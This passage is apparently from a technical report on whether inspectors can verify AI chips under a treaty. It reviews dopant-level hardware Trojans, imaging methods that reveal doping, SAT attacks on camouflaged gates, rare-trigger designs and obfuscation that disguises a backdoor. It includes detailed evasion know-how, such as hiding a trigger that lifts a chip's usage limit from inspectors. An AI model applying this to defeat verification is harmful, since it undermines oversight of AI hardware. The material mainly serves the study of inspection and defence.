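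The generator's last stage produces 128 bits at a time by encrypting a 128-bit value, c, using AES with a 128-bit key, K. Both c and K are unpredictable, so an outsider has a one in 2^128 chance of guessing the result. The altered version fixes every bit of K and all but n bits of c at values that the attacker knows. The result then depends on only n unknown bits, so the chance of guessing it rises to one in 2^n. Becker and colleagues tested n = 32, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all.

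The numbers still look random to anyone who does not know the fixed values, because AES scrambles its input thoroughly. They passed every test in the suite that NIST, the US standards agency, publishes for random-number generators.

Intel's design also tests itself each time it powers up by running a known input through the circuit and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the output with a stored value. Intel left out the usual test connections for security reasons, so an altered generator that passes this self-test passes all functional testing. A randomly chosen set of fixed values has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing, but the attacker can simulate one set after another until the checksum matches.

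The generator stores c and K in flip-flops, circuits that each hold one bit. The attacker changes four of the 32 transistors in each altered flip-flop. The other 28 keep switching, so power use stays similar. With n = 32, the attacker alters 224 flip-flops, or 896 transistors in all, a tiny target for anyone searching a large chip.

In their second case study, Becker and colleagues left every output correct and changed only how much power a circuit uses. The circuit performs the substitution step of AES and is built in a style that prevents power measurements from revealing the data. They altered two gates in one logic block. For one pair of input values, current now flows straight from the power supply to ground, although the output still settles close to the right voltage. The block then uses 121 femtojoules instead of 68. In simulation, an attacker who knew about the change could recover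 the secret key from the power measurements. Three standard power attacks, run without that knowledge, worked no better than on the original circuit.

Becker and colleagues argued that comparing images with the layout would not reveal changes in doping, because imaging reliably shows only metal, polysilicon and the outline of the doped area. They also argued that comparison with a "golden chip", one known to be genuine, would fail because nobody could establish that any chip was genuine. Even with a golden chip, they noted, comparing power use misses changes more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the surrounding circuit.

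The case studies support the claim that doping changes can do real damage and pass functional tests, but they give much weaker support to the claim that a microscope can't detect these changes. Both used simulations with a 45-nanometre cell library, so there was no chip to photograph. Becker and colleagues acknowledged that a dedicated setup might identify the type of doping, though they thought this impractical for a design with millions of transistors.

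They also thought the main practical obstacle for an attacker would be learning enough about the design and its test procedure. A state that cheats with its own chip does not have this problem.

### Making the doping visible

Within a year, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) replied with *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, which showed that an SEM can distinguish the types of doping that Becker and colleagues had swapped.

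Their test chip used a camouflaged cell that some of the same researchers had designed to stop piracy. Shiozaki, Hori and Fujino (2014), in *Diffusion Programmable Device*, describe it as a small look-up table whose four fixed bits give the output for each combination of two inputs. Doping alone sets each bit. They made the cell in a 180-nanometre process and confirmed that it could work as AND, OR, XOR or XNOR. Reading the bits from an image is as hard as finding Becker's altered gates, because both require detecting the same kind of change in doping.

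Sugawara and colleagues examined a chip made in the Japanese manufacturer Rohm's 180-nanometre process. It held ten versions of the cell, with ten copies of each. They polished the chip down to the contacts, which exposed the tops of the plugs and left the silicon below intact. They then photographed it with an optical microscope, an SEM and a focused ion beam, which can produce images as well as cut.

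The cells looked almost identical in the optical images, but in the SEM images, contacts with the same shape differed in brightness because of passive voltage contrast. The doping under a contact and the type of well around it determine how much silicon the contact can draw charge from, and this affects its brightness. The SEM distinguished all four combinations of doping and well. The ion beam distinguished only some of them, but Sugawara and colleagues considered that enough to detect the doping change.

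The brightness also depended on magnification:

| Doping under the contact | Type of well | Where this is normal | Brightness at 1,500× | Brightness at 6,000× to 30,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-type | n-type | p-channel transistor | White | Dark grey |
| n-type | n-type | Connection to the well | Black | Light grey |
| n-type | p-type | n-channel transistor | Black | Black |
| p-type | p-type | Connection to the well | Black | White |

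On these readings, the lower magnification would be enough to detect Becker's inverter, because the altered p-channel transistor would have black contacts instead of white ones. The altered n-channel contact would show up only at the higher magnification, as white instead of black.

An inspector could predict how bright each contact should be, using the doping in the declared layout and the many copies of each common cell, and then look for contacts that don't match.

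### The cost of covering a whole chip

The four-way test needs four times the magnification, so it takes up to 16 times as many images to cover the same area. At the lower magnification, each image covered 63 by 84 micrometres, and Sugawara and colleagues calculated that an AES circuit with about 15,000 gates would need 77 images. At the higher magnification, the same circuit could need about 1,200.

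They expected the calculation to scale to more advanced processes. If five images per thousand gates is about right, a chip with a billion gates would need around 5 million images at the lower magnification and up to 80 million at the higher one. Newer microscopes that record more pixels per image would reduce these numbers, but they would still be far more than the roughly 1,000 images per layer that Hepp and colleagues describe.

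The experiment proves little more than that doping can be visible. The team knew where the cells were and what each contained, the contacts were large by current standards, and the AES figure was calculated rather than taken from an actual survey. A useful next test would be to hide a few altered gates in a large circuit and count how many an analyst finds without being told where to look.

Researchers still dispute that this kind of imaging is practical, mostly because of its cost. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) accepts that an SEM or focused ion beam could find doping changes in theory, but calls this extremely difficult in large designs made with the latest processes. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, expect uniformly good dopant-sensitive images of a whole chip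 to be expensive and difficult to obtain, and left doping changes out of their study. These judgements are reasonable, but neither paper measured the cost.

Better equipment may make changes in doping easier to detect. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026) describes an instrument that mills a chip with ions and photographs it without exposing the surface to air. The developers got clear voltage contrast on a memory sample, with much less of the surface contamination that had caused problems for Farheen and colleagues. As far as the published summary shows, they have not tested the instrument on a chip whose doping was deliberately changed.

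Sugawara and colleagues pointed out that their result helps people looking for Trojans but harms companies that use doping to protect their designs. They left open whether any method could satisfy both groups. Treaty inspectors would face the same conflict, because images detailed enough to reveal cheating could also reveal commercial secrets.

### Gates that depend on threshold voltage

A designer can hide a logic gate's function without swapping dopant types. Foundries routinely offer transistors with several threshold voltages, since low-threshold transistors are fast and high-threshold ones waste less power. If a transistor's gate terminal receives a fixed voltage between two of these thresholds, the low-threshold version conducts and the high-threshold version does not, so the choice of transistor acts as a switch set permanently during manufacturing. A few such switches can determine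 which function a logic gate performs.

*Threshold-Dependent Camouflaged Cells to Secure Circuits Against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (2016) presents threshold-dependent cells as an improvement on look-alike cells, which may still have small structural differences that a better microscope could detect. Threshold-dependent cells have exactly the same structure whatever they compute. The paper relied on circuit simulations, but Iyengar, Vontela and colleagues later demonstrated gates of this general kind experimentally in *Threshold Defined Camouflaged Gates in 65Nm Technology for Reverse Engineering Protection* (2018).

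The imaging that worked for Sugawara and colleagues would probably not reveal these gates, because it depended on the type of doping under each contact and the type of well around it. Both are the same in high-threshold and low-threshold transistors. In older, flat transistors, the difference is mainly in how much dopant lies in the channel, under the gate, where there is no contact to appear bright. The nearest evidence comes from Shakya and colleagues, who heavily doped the channels of always-on transistors and still saw no difference in their SEM images.

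An SEM can also show doping more directly, because p-type and n-type silicon release different numbers of secondary electrons. In *Dopant profiling with the scanning electron microscope*, Elliott, Broom and Humphreys (2002) detected p-type regions only 1 nanometre across. They also measured contrast at concentrations below 10^16 dopant atoms per cubic centimetre, about one for every 5 million silicon atoms. That should be sensitive enough for the channel of a flat transistor. But they studied test structures and one kind of transistor, and an analyst would have to remove each gate or cut through it to see the channel.

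There appears to have been no public attempt to read threshold-dependent cells from images, so calling them either safe or broken would be a mistake.

Changing the threshold of a transistor in an ordinary NAND gate makes the gate faster or slower, but it normally remains a NAND gate. To hide a function by changing thresholds, the designer therefore needs a special cell several times the size of an ordinary NAND. This is a drawback for a treaty violator, because an inspector can certainly see the cell regardless of its doping, though they may not be able to tell what it does.

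### Slower instruments that see more

Chip makers examine doping themselves because a mistake in it can ruin a product. Their failure analysts use several methods that reveal more about it than voltage contrast does.

Selective etching is the simplest way to make doping differences visible. The analyst applies a chemical that dissolves silicon at a rate that depends on its doping, which creates differences in height that a microscope can show. The chemical treats the whole exposed surface at once, but the result depends on the mixture and timing, and fine detail is easily lost.

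Other methods drag a very sharp conducting tip across the silicon. In scanning capacitance microscopy, the tip measures how the silicon's ability to store charge changes with voltage. In scanning spreading resistance microscopy, the analyst presses the tip into the surface and measures the resistance. *A Strategic Review of a Novel Sample Preparation Method for Dopant Profiling* (Adhikari, Kaszuba and colleagues, 2022) lists these two and a microwave-based method as the main scanning-probe techniques for finding doping faults.

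Atom probe tomography produces a three-dimensional map of the atoms in a tiny piece of a transistor. The analyst shapes the piece into a needle, pulls atoms off its tip with a strong electric field and identifies them one at a time.

The table gives rough orders of magnitude, which vary with the instrument and the sample.

| Method | Finest detail | Area covered | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive voltage contrast | One contact | Thousands of square micrometres per image | Seconds to minutes per image |
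| Selective etching | Tens of nanometres | The whole exposed surface | Minutes to etch, then normal imaging |
| Scanning capacitance | About 10 nm | Up to tens of micrometres across | Minutes or more per scan, plus preparation |
| Spreading resistance | A few nanometres | Usually a few micrometres across | Slower, plus preparation |
| Atom probe tomography | Below 1 nm | A needle about 100 nm wide | Hours per needle, plus preparation |

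The methods that show doping in the most detail cover the smallest areas. Sample preparation is a large part of the difficulty. *Cross-Section Sample Preparation Method for Imaging Dopant Related Anomalies* (2014) calls seeing doping faults in a chip "extremely challenging" and describes cutting out the suspect spot with an ion beam. The cutting can damage the surface. In one 45-nanometre transistor, the doping signal disappeared after ion-beam preparation and came back only after three minutes of gentler milling.

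These slow methods are practical for a failure analyst because electrical tests have usually shown which transistor is faulty. An inspector looking for Becker's 896 transistors wouldn't know which ones to examine, and would need a faster method to identify suspicious gates, which the slow methods could then check.

### What changes in advanced transistors

The exchange between Becker and Sugawara covers only flat transistors, which manufacturers dope by firing atoms into the silicon through openings in a mask. Manufacturers make the FinFETs in leading AI chips differently.

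In a typical FinFET process, the manufacturer removes the ends of each fin and grows doped crystal in their place. This crystal is usually silicon-germanium in p-channel transistors and phosphorus-doped silicon in n-channel ones, so swapping the two would change the material as well as the doping. The crystals tend to differ in shape, and germanium scatters more electrons than silicon does, so the swap might show up in ordinary backscattered-electron images. Becker's trick might therefore be easier to detect in a FinFET than in the flat transistors he and his colleagues studied. This is only an inference from the manufacturing process, and nobody appears to have published a test of it.

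In a FinFET, the fin contains little dopant, and manufacturers set the threshold voltage largely through the metals in the gate. Transistors with different thresholds may have metal films that differ in composition, or in thickness by a nanometre or so. Dopant imaging would not detect these differences in the metal. A transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through a very thin slice of the chip, can show the films, but only for the few transistors in the slice.

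Even chip makers find doping in FinFETs hard to study. Adhikari, Kaszuba and colleagues report in *A Novel Sample Preparation Approach for Dopant Profiling of 14 nm FinFET* that investigations frequently end with "no defect found" when the suspected cause is doping in the channel. These investigators have the design and often know which transistor malfunctioned. Analysts have since used scanning capacitance microscopy to show doping in the individual fins of 14-nanometre memory cells, but only in a prepared cross-section of a few transistors.

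Electron holography, which measures how a sample shifts the electron waves passing through it, is another option. *An approach to extend electron holography into characterization on dopant profiles* describes its use on 14-nanometre FinFETs and reports that it gives foundries faster feedback than scanning capacitance and atom probe tomography. The method still needs a thin slice of the sample. Gribelyuk, Mehta and colleagues (2022), in *Two-dimensional dopant potential mapping in a fin field effect transistor*, explain that the doping is hard to map because fins, metal and insulation overlap along the beam's path.

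Gate-all-around transistors are even harder to inspect because the channel is a stack of thin silicon sheets, each wrapped in gate metals. In a 2026 paper, researchers used spreading resistance to map the charge carriers inside sheets 5.5 nanometres thick, which they described as a first. Inspectors are unlikely to do this routinely any time soon.

Whether doping is visible also depends on which side of the chip the analyst starts from. Sugawara and colleagues polished from the front and kept the wells, because the contrast depends on them. An analyst who starts from the back can photograph the wells first, but much of the silicon that produced the contrast may be gone by the time the fins appear. The image of fins that Vickers and colleagues published therefore does not show that a change in doping would be visible in the same view. An inspector who wanted to see both the fins and the doping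 contrast would probably need at least two copies of the chip, one for each direction.

No public experiment appears to have tested whether an analyst can find a deliberate doping change in a FinFET or gate-all-around chip, the kinds most relevant to a treaty on AI.

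## Can testing a working chip reveal what its camouflaged gates do?

An analyst who cannot tell from an image what a gate does may still work it out from the chip's behaviour. This requires a second, working copy of the chip, which researchers call an oracle. The analyst applies inputs to the oracle and reads its outputs. The same method applies whether the designer hid the gate's function with dummy contacts, doping changes or altered threshold voltages.

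### Testing one gate at a time

Suppose an image shows a cell that could be a NAND, NOR or XOR gate. Wang and colleagues explain that two tests are enough to identify it. With both inputs at 0, an XOR gate outputs 0 and the other two output 1. With one input at 0 and the other at 1, a NAND gate outputs 1 and a NOR gate outputs 0.

The cell usually sits deep inside a larger circuit, so the analyst has to find circuit inputs that put the right values on the cell and also let its output reach a point where they can read it. Software for this already exists because factory testers face the same problem when they look for defects.

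In 2013 Rajendran and colleagues, who designed the 19-contact cell, tried to block this kind of testing by camouflaging gates that interfere with one another. If one camouflaged gate lies on another's path to the output, the analyst can't test either without knowing the other's function. They expected the analyst would have to try every combination of functions, which could take thousands of years.

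### The SAT attack

The SAT attack avoids this problem by testing all the hidden gates together. It relies on a SAT solver (SAT is short for Boolean satisfiability), a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values of 0 and 1 that make it true or proves that there are none. The attack has five steps:

1. The analyst writes the circuit as a formula. For each hidden gate, the formula includes every function the gate might have, plus a few selector bits that choose between them. Each setting of the selector bits represents one candidate circuit.
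2. The analyst makes two copies of the formula, with the same inputs but separate selector bits, and runs the solver to find an input on which the two copies give different outputs.
3. The analyst applies that input to the oracle and records the output.
4. The analyst adds the result to the formula as a condition that both copies must meet. This discards every candidate that would have given a different output, without anyone having to list them.
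5. The analyst repeats steps 2 to 4 until the solver proves that no such input is left.

The remaining candidates then give the same outputs for every input, so any of them describes what the chip does. Wang and colleagues point out that the result may not match the chip gate for gate, since different sets of gates can compute the same function.

A small example circuit has three inputs, a, b and c, and two camouflaged gates, g1 and g2. Its output is y = g2(g1(a,b),c). Each gate could be NAND, NOR or XOR, so there are nine candidate combinations. In the real chip, g1 is NAND and g2 is NOR.

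Suppose the solver first finds the input 000, where a, b and c are all 0. The oracle returns 0, which matches only three of the nine candidates. These three do not all give the same output for 010. The oracle again returns 0, and only the correct candidate remains.

| g1 | g2 | Output for 000 | Output for 010 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAND | NAND | 1 | 1 | Discarded after 000 |
| NAND | NOR | 0 | 0 | Remains |
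| NAND | XOR | 1 | 1 | Discarded after 000 |
| NOR | NAND | 1 | 1 | Discarded after 000 |
| NOR | NOR | 0 | 1 | Discarded after 010 |
| NOR | XOR | 1 | 0 | Discarded after 000 |
| XOR | NAND | 1 | 1 | Discarded after 000 |
| XOR | NOR | 1 | 0 | Discarded after 000 |
| XOR | XOR | 0 | 1 | Discarded after 010 |

Two of the eight possible inputs were enough. Every query rules out at least one candidate, because two candidates that disagree can't both be right, but some rule out far more than others. If the solver had started with 001, seven of the nine candidates would have remained.

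The answer is reliable only if the real circuit is among the candidates. The correct circuit in this example outputs 1 only for input 110. A broken or altered chip that always output 0 would also have returned 0 for both queries, and the analyst would have recorded NAND and NOR. Covert gates, whose dead inputs look live, create this risk for an analyst who doesn't suspect them.

### The first results

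El Massad, Garg and Tripunitara published the attack on camouflaged circuits in 2015, in *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging*. They tested it on ten standard benchmark circuits, hiding as many gates in each as Rajendran and colleagues had. The five smallest circuits had 133 to 393 gates, of which 6 to 10 were hidden, and the attack took less than a second on each. The table shows the five largest.

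| Circuit | Gates | Hidden gates | Candidates, at three functions per gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| c5315 | 2,406 | 63 | About 10^30 |
| c7552 | 3,512 | 65 | About 10^31 |
| s5378 | 2,779 | 56 | About 5 × 10^26 |
| s9234 | 5,597 | 79 | About 5 × 10^37 |
| s38584 | 19,234 | 128 | About 10^61 |

The attack solved all of them in under an hour, with at most about 70 queries each. Choosing gates that interfere with one another gave no clear advantage over choosing them at random. Camouflaging more gates didn't help much either, and the attack still worked on a 160-gate circuit with every gate camouflaged.

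The same year, *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms* (Subramanyan, Ray and Malik, 2015) applied a SAT-based attack to circuits locked with a secret key. Finding that key is mathematically the same problem as identifying camouflaged gates, because the selector bits of a camouflaged circuit act as an unknown key. NYU Abu Dhabi, whose researchers had worked on choosing gates that interfere, accepts that the attack defeats that method and every other way of choosing which gates to hide.

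A designer could instead give each hidden gate more possible functions. Shamsi, Li and colleagues tried this in *Circuit Obfuscation and Oracle-guided Attacks* by replacing gates in the 160-gate circuit with look-up tables, which can perform any function of their inputs. With 32 six-input tables, the attack needed 257 queries but still took less than three seconds. A large block of programmable logic would be much harder to solve, but they cite estimates that programmable logic takes about 30 times the area of ordinary logic, uses 10 times the power and is three to four times slower, so it would be practical only for critical parts of a chip.

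### Circuits that resist the attack

The SAT attack is fast because most queries discard many candidates. Designers responded with circuits in which almost every query discards only one.

The best-known method uses a tree of AND gates, which outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1. The designer gives each input a camouflaged cell that could be either a buffer or an inverter. The tree then outputs 1 for a single secret input pattern, determined by which cells are inverters. With n inputs, there are 2^n candidates for that pattern.

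In a tree with four inputs, the secret pattern might be 1010. If the analyst tries 0000, the oracle returns 0, which rules out only that pattern and leaves 15 candidates. Each further wrong guess rules out one more. If the analyst tries 1010, the oracle returns 1 and the search ends. With 64 inputs there are about 18 billion billion patterns, and trying them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years.

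*CamoPerturb*, by Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues, achieves a similar result by altering the ordinary logic so that it gives the wrong output for one chosen input pattern, then adding a small camouflaged block that corrects the error. An analyst who copies only the ordinary logic gets a circuit that is wrong for that one pattern, and has to find the pattern to fix it. According to *Provably Secure Camouflaging Strategy for IC Protection* (Li, Shamsi and colleagues, 2019), this takes 2^(n−1) queries on average, but a lucky guess can again end the search at once.

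Li and colleagues designed a circuit in which a lucky query can't expose the tree's pattern. They connect the tree's output to an OR gate that looks normal but ignores that input, much like a covert gate. The tree never affects the circuit, so no query produces a revealing 1. Each query can rule out only one candidate for the pattern the tree would respond to if its connection were live.

Researchers added 64-input trees to a set of benchmark circuits and ran the SAT attack for up to 150,000 seconds (about 42 hours). The attack did not resolve any output of any circuit. In a large benchmark, the trees added less than 2% to the area and power.

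These results depend on the tree being isolated and its inputs varying independently. If a wire carries a signal from the middle of the tree to another output, the analyst can solve the tree in parts. Two 32-input halves would need about 2 × 2^32 queries instead of 2^64. Li and colleagues also camouflaged a large tree that already existed in one benchmark, but the signals feeding it were so closely related that the attack succeeded in 8.5 seconds with 70 queries.

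### Copies that are almost right

Hiding a circuit from the SAT attack in this way has a serious drawback. A wrong candidate differs from the real circuit on very few inputs, so it takes many queries to discard but is also an excellent copy. *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (2021) describes the same trade-off in locked circuits, where schemes that force a huge number of queries leave a circuit with the wrong key working almost perfectly.

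Someone pirating a chip may not care about an error on one input in 2^64. Designers therefore usually combine a tree or similar block with ordinary camouflage, which causes frequent errors. Two attacks take advantage of this by solving the ordinary camouflage and leaving the rest:

- AppSAT, which Shamsi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Appsat*, introduced, pauses the SAT attack from time to time and estimates how often the best current candidate gives a wrong output. It stops once the error rate is low enough.
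- Double DIP, by Shen and Zhou (2017), in *Double DIP*, looks for inputs that discard at least two wrong candidates at once. This steers the search away from inputs that test only one secret pattern. They report that it defeated locked circuits strengthened with SARLock, a scheme that works on much the same principle as the AND tree.

An analyst can also look for the protective block and remove it. The output of a large AND tree is almost always 0, which is unusual for a wire in ordinary logic. Software can estimate how often each wire in the netlist carries a 1 and pick out the extreme cases. *Reverse engineering attack on minterm-camouflaged circuit* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) likewise exploited structural weaknesses in CamoPerturb. Li and colleagues responded by camouflaging the gates inside the tree and adding dummy connections to it. Their detection software then found no unusual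 wires and no tree with more than four inputs. These changes increased the area by a further 5.1% on average.

Designers may be able to avoid the trade-off. In *On The Approximation Resiliency Of Logic Locking And Ic Camouflaging Schemes*, Shamsi, Meade and colleagues (2018) describe schemes that need many queries and also produce frequent errors when the analyst guesses wrong, and say that approximate attacks have no advantage against these schemes.

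An approximate answer is much less useful to an inspector than to a pirate, because it leaves uncertain how the chip responds to a few rare inputs. A cheater would want to hide a secret function in those responses. AppSAT's error estimate doesn't help, because it relies on a sample of inputs that will almost certainly miss the rare ones.

### Reaching the chip's internal state

The benchmark attacks assume the analyst can control and read the values stored in the chip's flip-flops, which affect the chip's outputs along with the current inputs. Manufacturers usually connect the flip-flops into a scan chain for testing. In test mode, the chain passes bits from one flip-flop to the next, so a tester can load any set of stored values, run the chip for one clock cycle and read out the new values.

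Shakya and colleagues explain that a scan chain divides a chip into many small blocks of logic that the analyst can test separately. A scan chain would also have exposed Becker and colleagues' changes to Intel's random-number generator if Intel's design had included such a chain, because a flip-flop with a fixed output can't pass on the bits sent through it.

Without scan access, the analyst can reach an internal state only by applying a sequence of ordinary inputs. They can still use a solver by making one copy of the logic for each clock cycle and feeding the stored values from each copy into the next. The solver's formula grows with every cycle, and some states may be reachable only after a very long sequence.

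*Reverse Engineering Camouflaged Sequential Circuits Without Scan Access* (El Massad, Garg and Tripunitara, 2017) presents an attack that works under these conditions, so blocking the scan chain slows the analyst down but does not make a camouflaged chip safe. *KC2* (Shamsi, Li and colleagues) notes that the first such attack took far longer than attacks on circuits without stored values, and presents a faster method.

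### What solvers struggle with

Even with full scan access, some blocks of logic are too difficult for a SAT solver. Wang and colleagues name multipliers and encryption circuits as the main examples. Most output bits in these circuits depend on many input bits in complicated ways, so the solver can rule out few possibilities without working through them in detail. Chen, Fu and colleagues proposed a different search method for such circuits in *GenUnlock*. It starts with a set of guesses at the key, keeps those that best match the chip and combines them to make new guesses.

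AI chips contain huge numbers of multipliers, but many handle numbers short enough for an analyst to avoid this limit by testing every pair of inputs without a solver. A multiplier for two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible input pairs. One for two 16-bit numbers has about 4.3 billion, which is still practical to test if the analyst can send inputs at close to full speed. Large multipliers and blocks that combine several operations are harder to test.

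Size is a further problem, because the largest circuit in the 2015 tests had fewer than 20,000 gates and a chip can have a billion. The added difficulty is smaller than these counts suggest, since the analyst can work on each block between flip-flops separately. Wang and colleagues describe dividing the work further, into groups of gates, by tracing back from each output to the gates that can affect it. The analyst solves the group with the fewest hidden gates first, which often makes the next group easier.

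The number of suspect gates also affects how well testing works. The 2015 tests assumed that the analyst knew which gates were camouflaged. Except in the trial with all 160 gates hidden, these were at most 7% of the gates in each of the ten circuits. Li and colleagues tested a harder case, in which every cell in a circuit was suspect and ten had been changed to look like something else. The SAT attack resolved some circuits with fewer than 1,600 gates but ran out of time on the larger ones. Shakya and colleagues likewise report that neither the SAT attack nor gate-by-gate testing scaled well to circuits with covert gates, which pose the same problem.

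These experiments date from 2015 to 2019, and solvers and computers have improved since then. An analyst today could probably handle somewhat larger circuits, but faster computers alone would not overcome a search that doubles in length with each added input.

### Testing against a declared netlist

An inspector with a declared layout can derive a netlist from it and use the netlist to predict the chip's outputs. They then need to find out whether the chip is equivalent to the netlist, meaning that it gives the same outputs for every input and every internal state. Once the inspector has ruled out a defect or a test error, a single mismatch shows that the chip is not equivalent, even if they don't know which gate caused it.

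Chip designers routinely check whether two netlists are equivalent. Their software feeds the same inputs to both, joins each pair of matching outputs with an XOR gate, and uses a solver to look for an input that makes any of these XOR gates output 1. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the netlists are equivalent. But this method needs a netlist for both circuits, and an inspector has only a physical chip to compare with the declaration. Without further information, the inspector could prove equivalence only by testing every input in every state.

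Images can provide the missing information by limiting which functions each cell might perform. The inspector lists every function that fits each cell's image, so the declared netlist becomes one candidate among many. A solver can then search for inputs that would produce different outputs from another candidate than from the declared netlist. In the earlier example, suppose the declaration gives NAND and NOR. Input 000 would distinguish six of the other eight candidates from the declared netlist, and 010 would distinguish the remaining two. The inspector can work out these tests before receiving the chip because the declaration provides the expected outputs.

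A declaration also makes some of the resistant schemes much easier to check. Suppose the declared netlist includes a 64-input AND tree that outputs 1 for only one input pattern. If the inspector can control the tree's inputs and observe its output, they can check it with a single test by applying that pattern. If even one declared buffer is an inverter in the real chip, the tree outputs 0 instead of 1. A pirate without the declaration would have to search for the pattern, which would take centuries.

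### Rare triggers

A cheater would therefore want a difference that the inspector could not infer from the declared netlist. If a fraction p of all inputs reveals the difference, the chance that N random tests all miss it is (1 − p)^N. The inspector needs about 3/p tests for a 95% chance of finding it. A change that affects one input in a thousand would take about 3,000 tests, which is very easy. Random tests would almost immediately reveal a hidden function that makes the chip behave differently most of the time.

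A trigger that responds to one exact pattern is far harder to find:

| Length of the pattern | Random tests for a 95% chance of finding it | Time at a billion tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | About 200,000 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 32 bits | About 13 billion | 13 seconds |
| 64 bits | About 5.5 × 10^19 | About 1,750 years |
| 128 bits | About 10^39 | About 3 × 10^22 years |

These times are optimistic. Loading a scan chain of 10,000 flip-flops takes 10,000 clock cycles, so at 100 million cycles per second the search for a 32-bit pattern would take about 15 days instead of 13 seconds. The trigger could also require several patterns in a particular order, in which case no single pattern would activate it.

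The trigger changes the output for only one input in 2^64, but it could switch on something much larger, such as a mode that lifts a limit on the chip's use. An inspector can't ignore that input the way a pirate can, so the trade-off that weakens commercial camouflage may not matter to a treaty violator.

Look-alike cells could hide such a trigger. Suppose the declared netlist contains two AND trees that detect different patterns on the same 64 wires, and a final gate that outputs 1 only if both trees do. According to the declaration, this can never happen. In the real chip, the cheater has swapped some buffers and inverters so that both trees detect the same secret pattern. If the inspector tries either declared pattern, the final gate outputs 0, as expected. An inspector who knows the cells are ambiguous could use a solver to look for an input that would expose the trick, but the secret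 pattern could be any of 2^64, and each needs its own test.

The block is easier to find by studying the declared netlist than by testing the chip. Design software normally removes logic that can't affect an output, so the block's presence would be suspicious. The method that finds AND trees by looking for wires that are almost always 0 would also flag the block, along with some harmless circuits, since chips contain many signals that rarely change, such as error signals. The inspector could then cut into the cells that feed these wires and check them directly, which would be far less work than cutting into every gate.

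## Can a chip be made to look like a different working design?

An analyst who knows that some gates are camouflaged can mark the gaps in the netlist and try to fill them by testing a working chip. But if the analyst mistakes camouflaged gates for ordinary ones, the netlist will be false, and it may look complete and give them no reason to test anything. A state that wants to deceive an inspector needs the inspector to make this mistake, because an inspector who sees gaps will ask about them.

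*REVERSIM* (2023) describes software that researchers use to study how people reverse engineer circuits. The software shows an obviously camouflaged gate as an ink blot and a covert gate as an ordinary gate, such as an OR gate.

Camouflaging gates at random is unlikely to produce a believable false netlist. Keshavarz, Paar and Holcomb (2017) point out in *Design Automation for Obfuscated Circuits with Multiple Viable Functions* that a camouflaged circuit has only a small fraction of all possible functions open to it. Ten cells with three possible functions each allow at most 59,049 circuits, but there are about 18 billion billion ways to map six inputs to one output. Another function that makes sense for the chip will therefore almost never turn up by chance. An analyst who knows what the chip is for can discard the functions that don't make sense, and Keshavarz and colleagues say that obfuscated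 arithmetic is usually easy to recover.

So the designer has to build in the believable alternatives. Keshavarz and colleagues did this for substitution tables, small blocks of logic that scramble data inside a cipher. Their circuit could be any of 16 tables and took up the area of 141 NAND gates, compared with about 30 for a single table. But they assumed that the analyst would recognise the camouflaged cells, so the analyst would still be left with an unresolved netlist that has 16 sensible readings.

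### Two functions in one circuit

*Doppelganger Obfuscation* (Hoffmann and Paar, 2021) presents a method that aims to leave the analyst with only one sensible reading of the chip, and a wrong one. The designer writes one description of the function the analyst should see and another of the function the chip should perform. Software then produces a circuit for the visible function and a list of gate inputs to disconnect. If the manufacturer replaces the affected gates with camouflaged ones that ignore those inputs, the chip performs the hidden function.

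For these gates, Hoffmann and Paar suggest covert gates or Rambus' commercial library.

Doppelganger applies to logic that selects a binary code, such as an address on a bus (a shared set of wires that carries data between parts of a chip). Its main target is the state machine, the control circuit that takes a device through its tasks in order. A state machine stores its current state as a code in flip-flops, and logic gates work out the next code. Hoffmann and Paar give an example with four states:

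| Current state | Code | Next state the analyst sees | Actual next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00 | B | C |
| B | 11 | C | C, but the chip never reaches B |
| C | 01 | D | D |
| D | 10 | D | D |

An OR gate sets the left bit of the next code to 1 if the machine is in state A, C or D. If the input for state A is a dummy, the code that follows A is 01 instead of 11, so the machine goes to C.

A dummy input in this scheme can only turn a 1 into a 0, so the code for the apparent state must have a 1 everywhere that the code for the actual state does. Two states therefore can't stand in for each other, because each code would need more 1s than the other. The visible function must also include every signal that the hidden function uses, and it can't require longer codes.

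Within these limits, the software will find suitable codes if any exist, though the search can be slow. Making the visible design believable is up to the designer, and the software does not guarantee that the camouflaged gates will stay hidden.

### Hiding one encryption mode behind another

Hoffmann and Paar tested the method on an encryption coprocessor they had designed. It has an AES block, a random-number generator and registers for the key, the plaintext and the output, all connected by a 16-bit bus. A state machine controls the order of operations, and a bus controller selects which part sends data and which receives it.

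The coprocessor encrypts in CBC mode, which combines each block of plaintext with the previous encrypted block and then encrypts the result. In the first case study, Hoffmann and Paar made the coprocessor appear to use CFB mode, which encrypts the previous output and then combines the result with the plaintext. This took three changes to the visible state machine and one to the visible bus controller. Software for recovering state machines from netlists returned the false one.

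They also tried a version in which six of the visible transitions led to random states. The recovered state machine omitted three of the real states and ended in a loop. The result might confuse a pirate, but an inspector would see that the design could not work.

The second case study used the method to hide a backdoor. The table gives the area of each version in gate equivalents, where one gate equivalent is the area of a two-input NAND gate.

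| Version | What the analyst sees | What the chip does | Dummy inputs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, ten runs | CBC | CBC | 0 | 16,686 to 16,776 |
| Plausible disguise | CFB | CBC | 4 | 16,770 |
| Random disguise | An unworkable sequence | CBC | 6 | 16,775 |
| Backdoor | CBC | CBC, but leaks the key | 6 | 16,683 |

The disguised versions are about the same size as the unmodified ones because the area depends more on which codes the software picks than on the disguise. However, these figures come from synthesis, the step in which software uses a cell library, here a 45-nanometre one, to convert a design into gates. Hoffmann and Paar did not manufacture a chip, and the figures exclude any extra cost of manufacturing the camouflaged gates.

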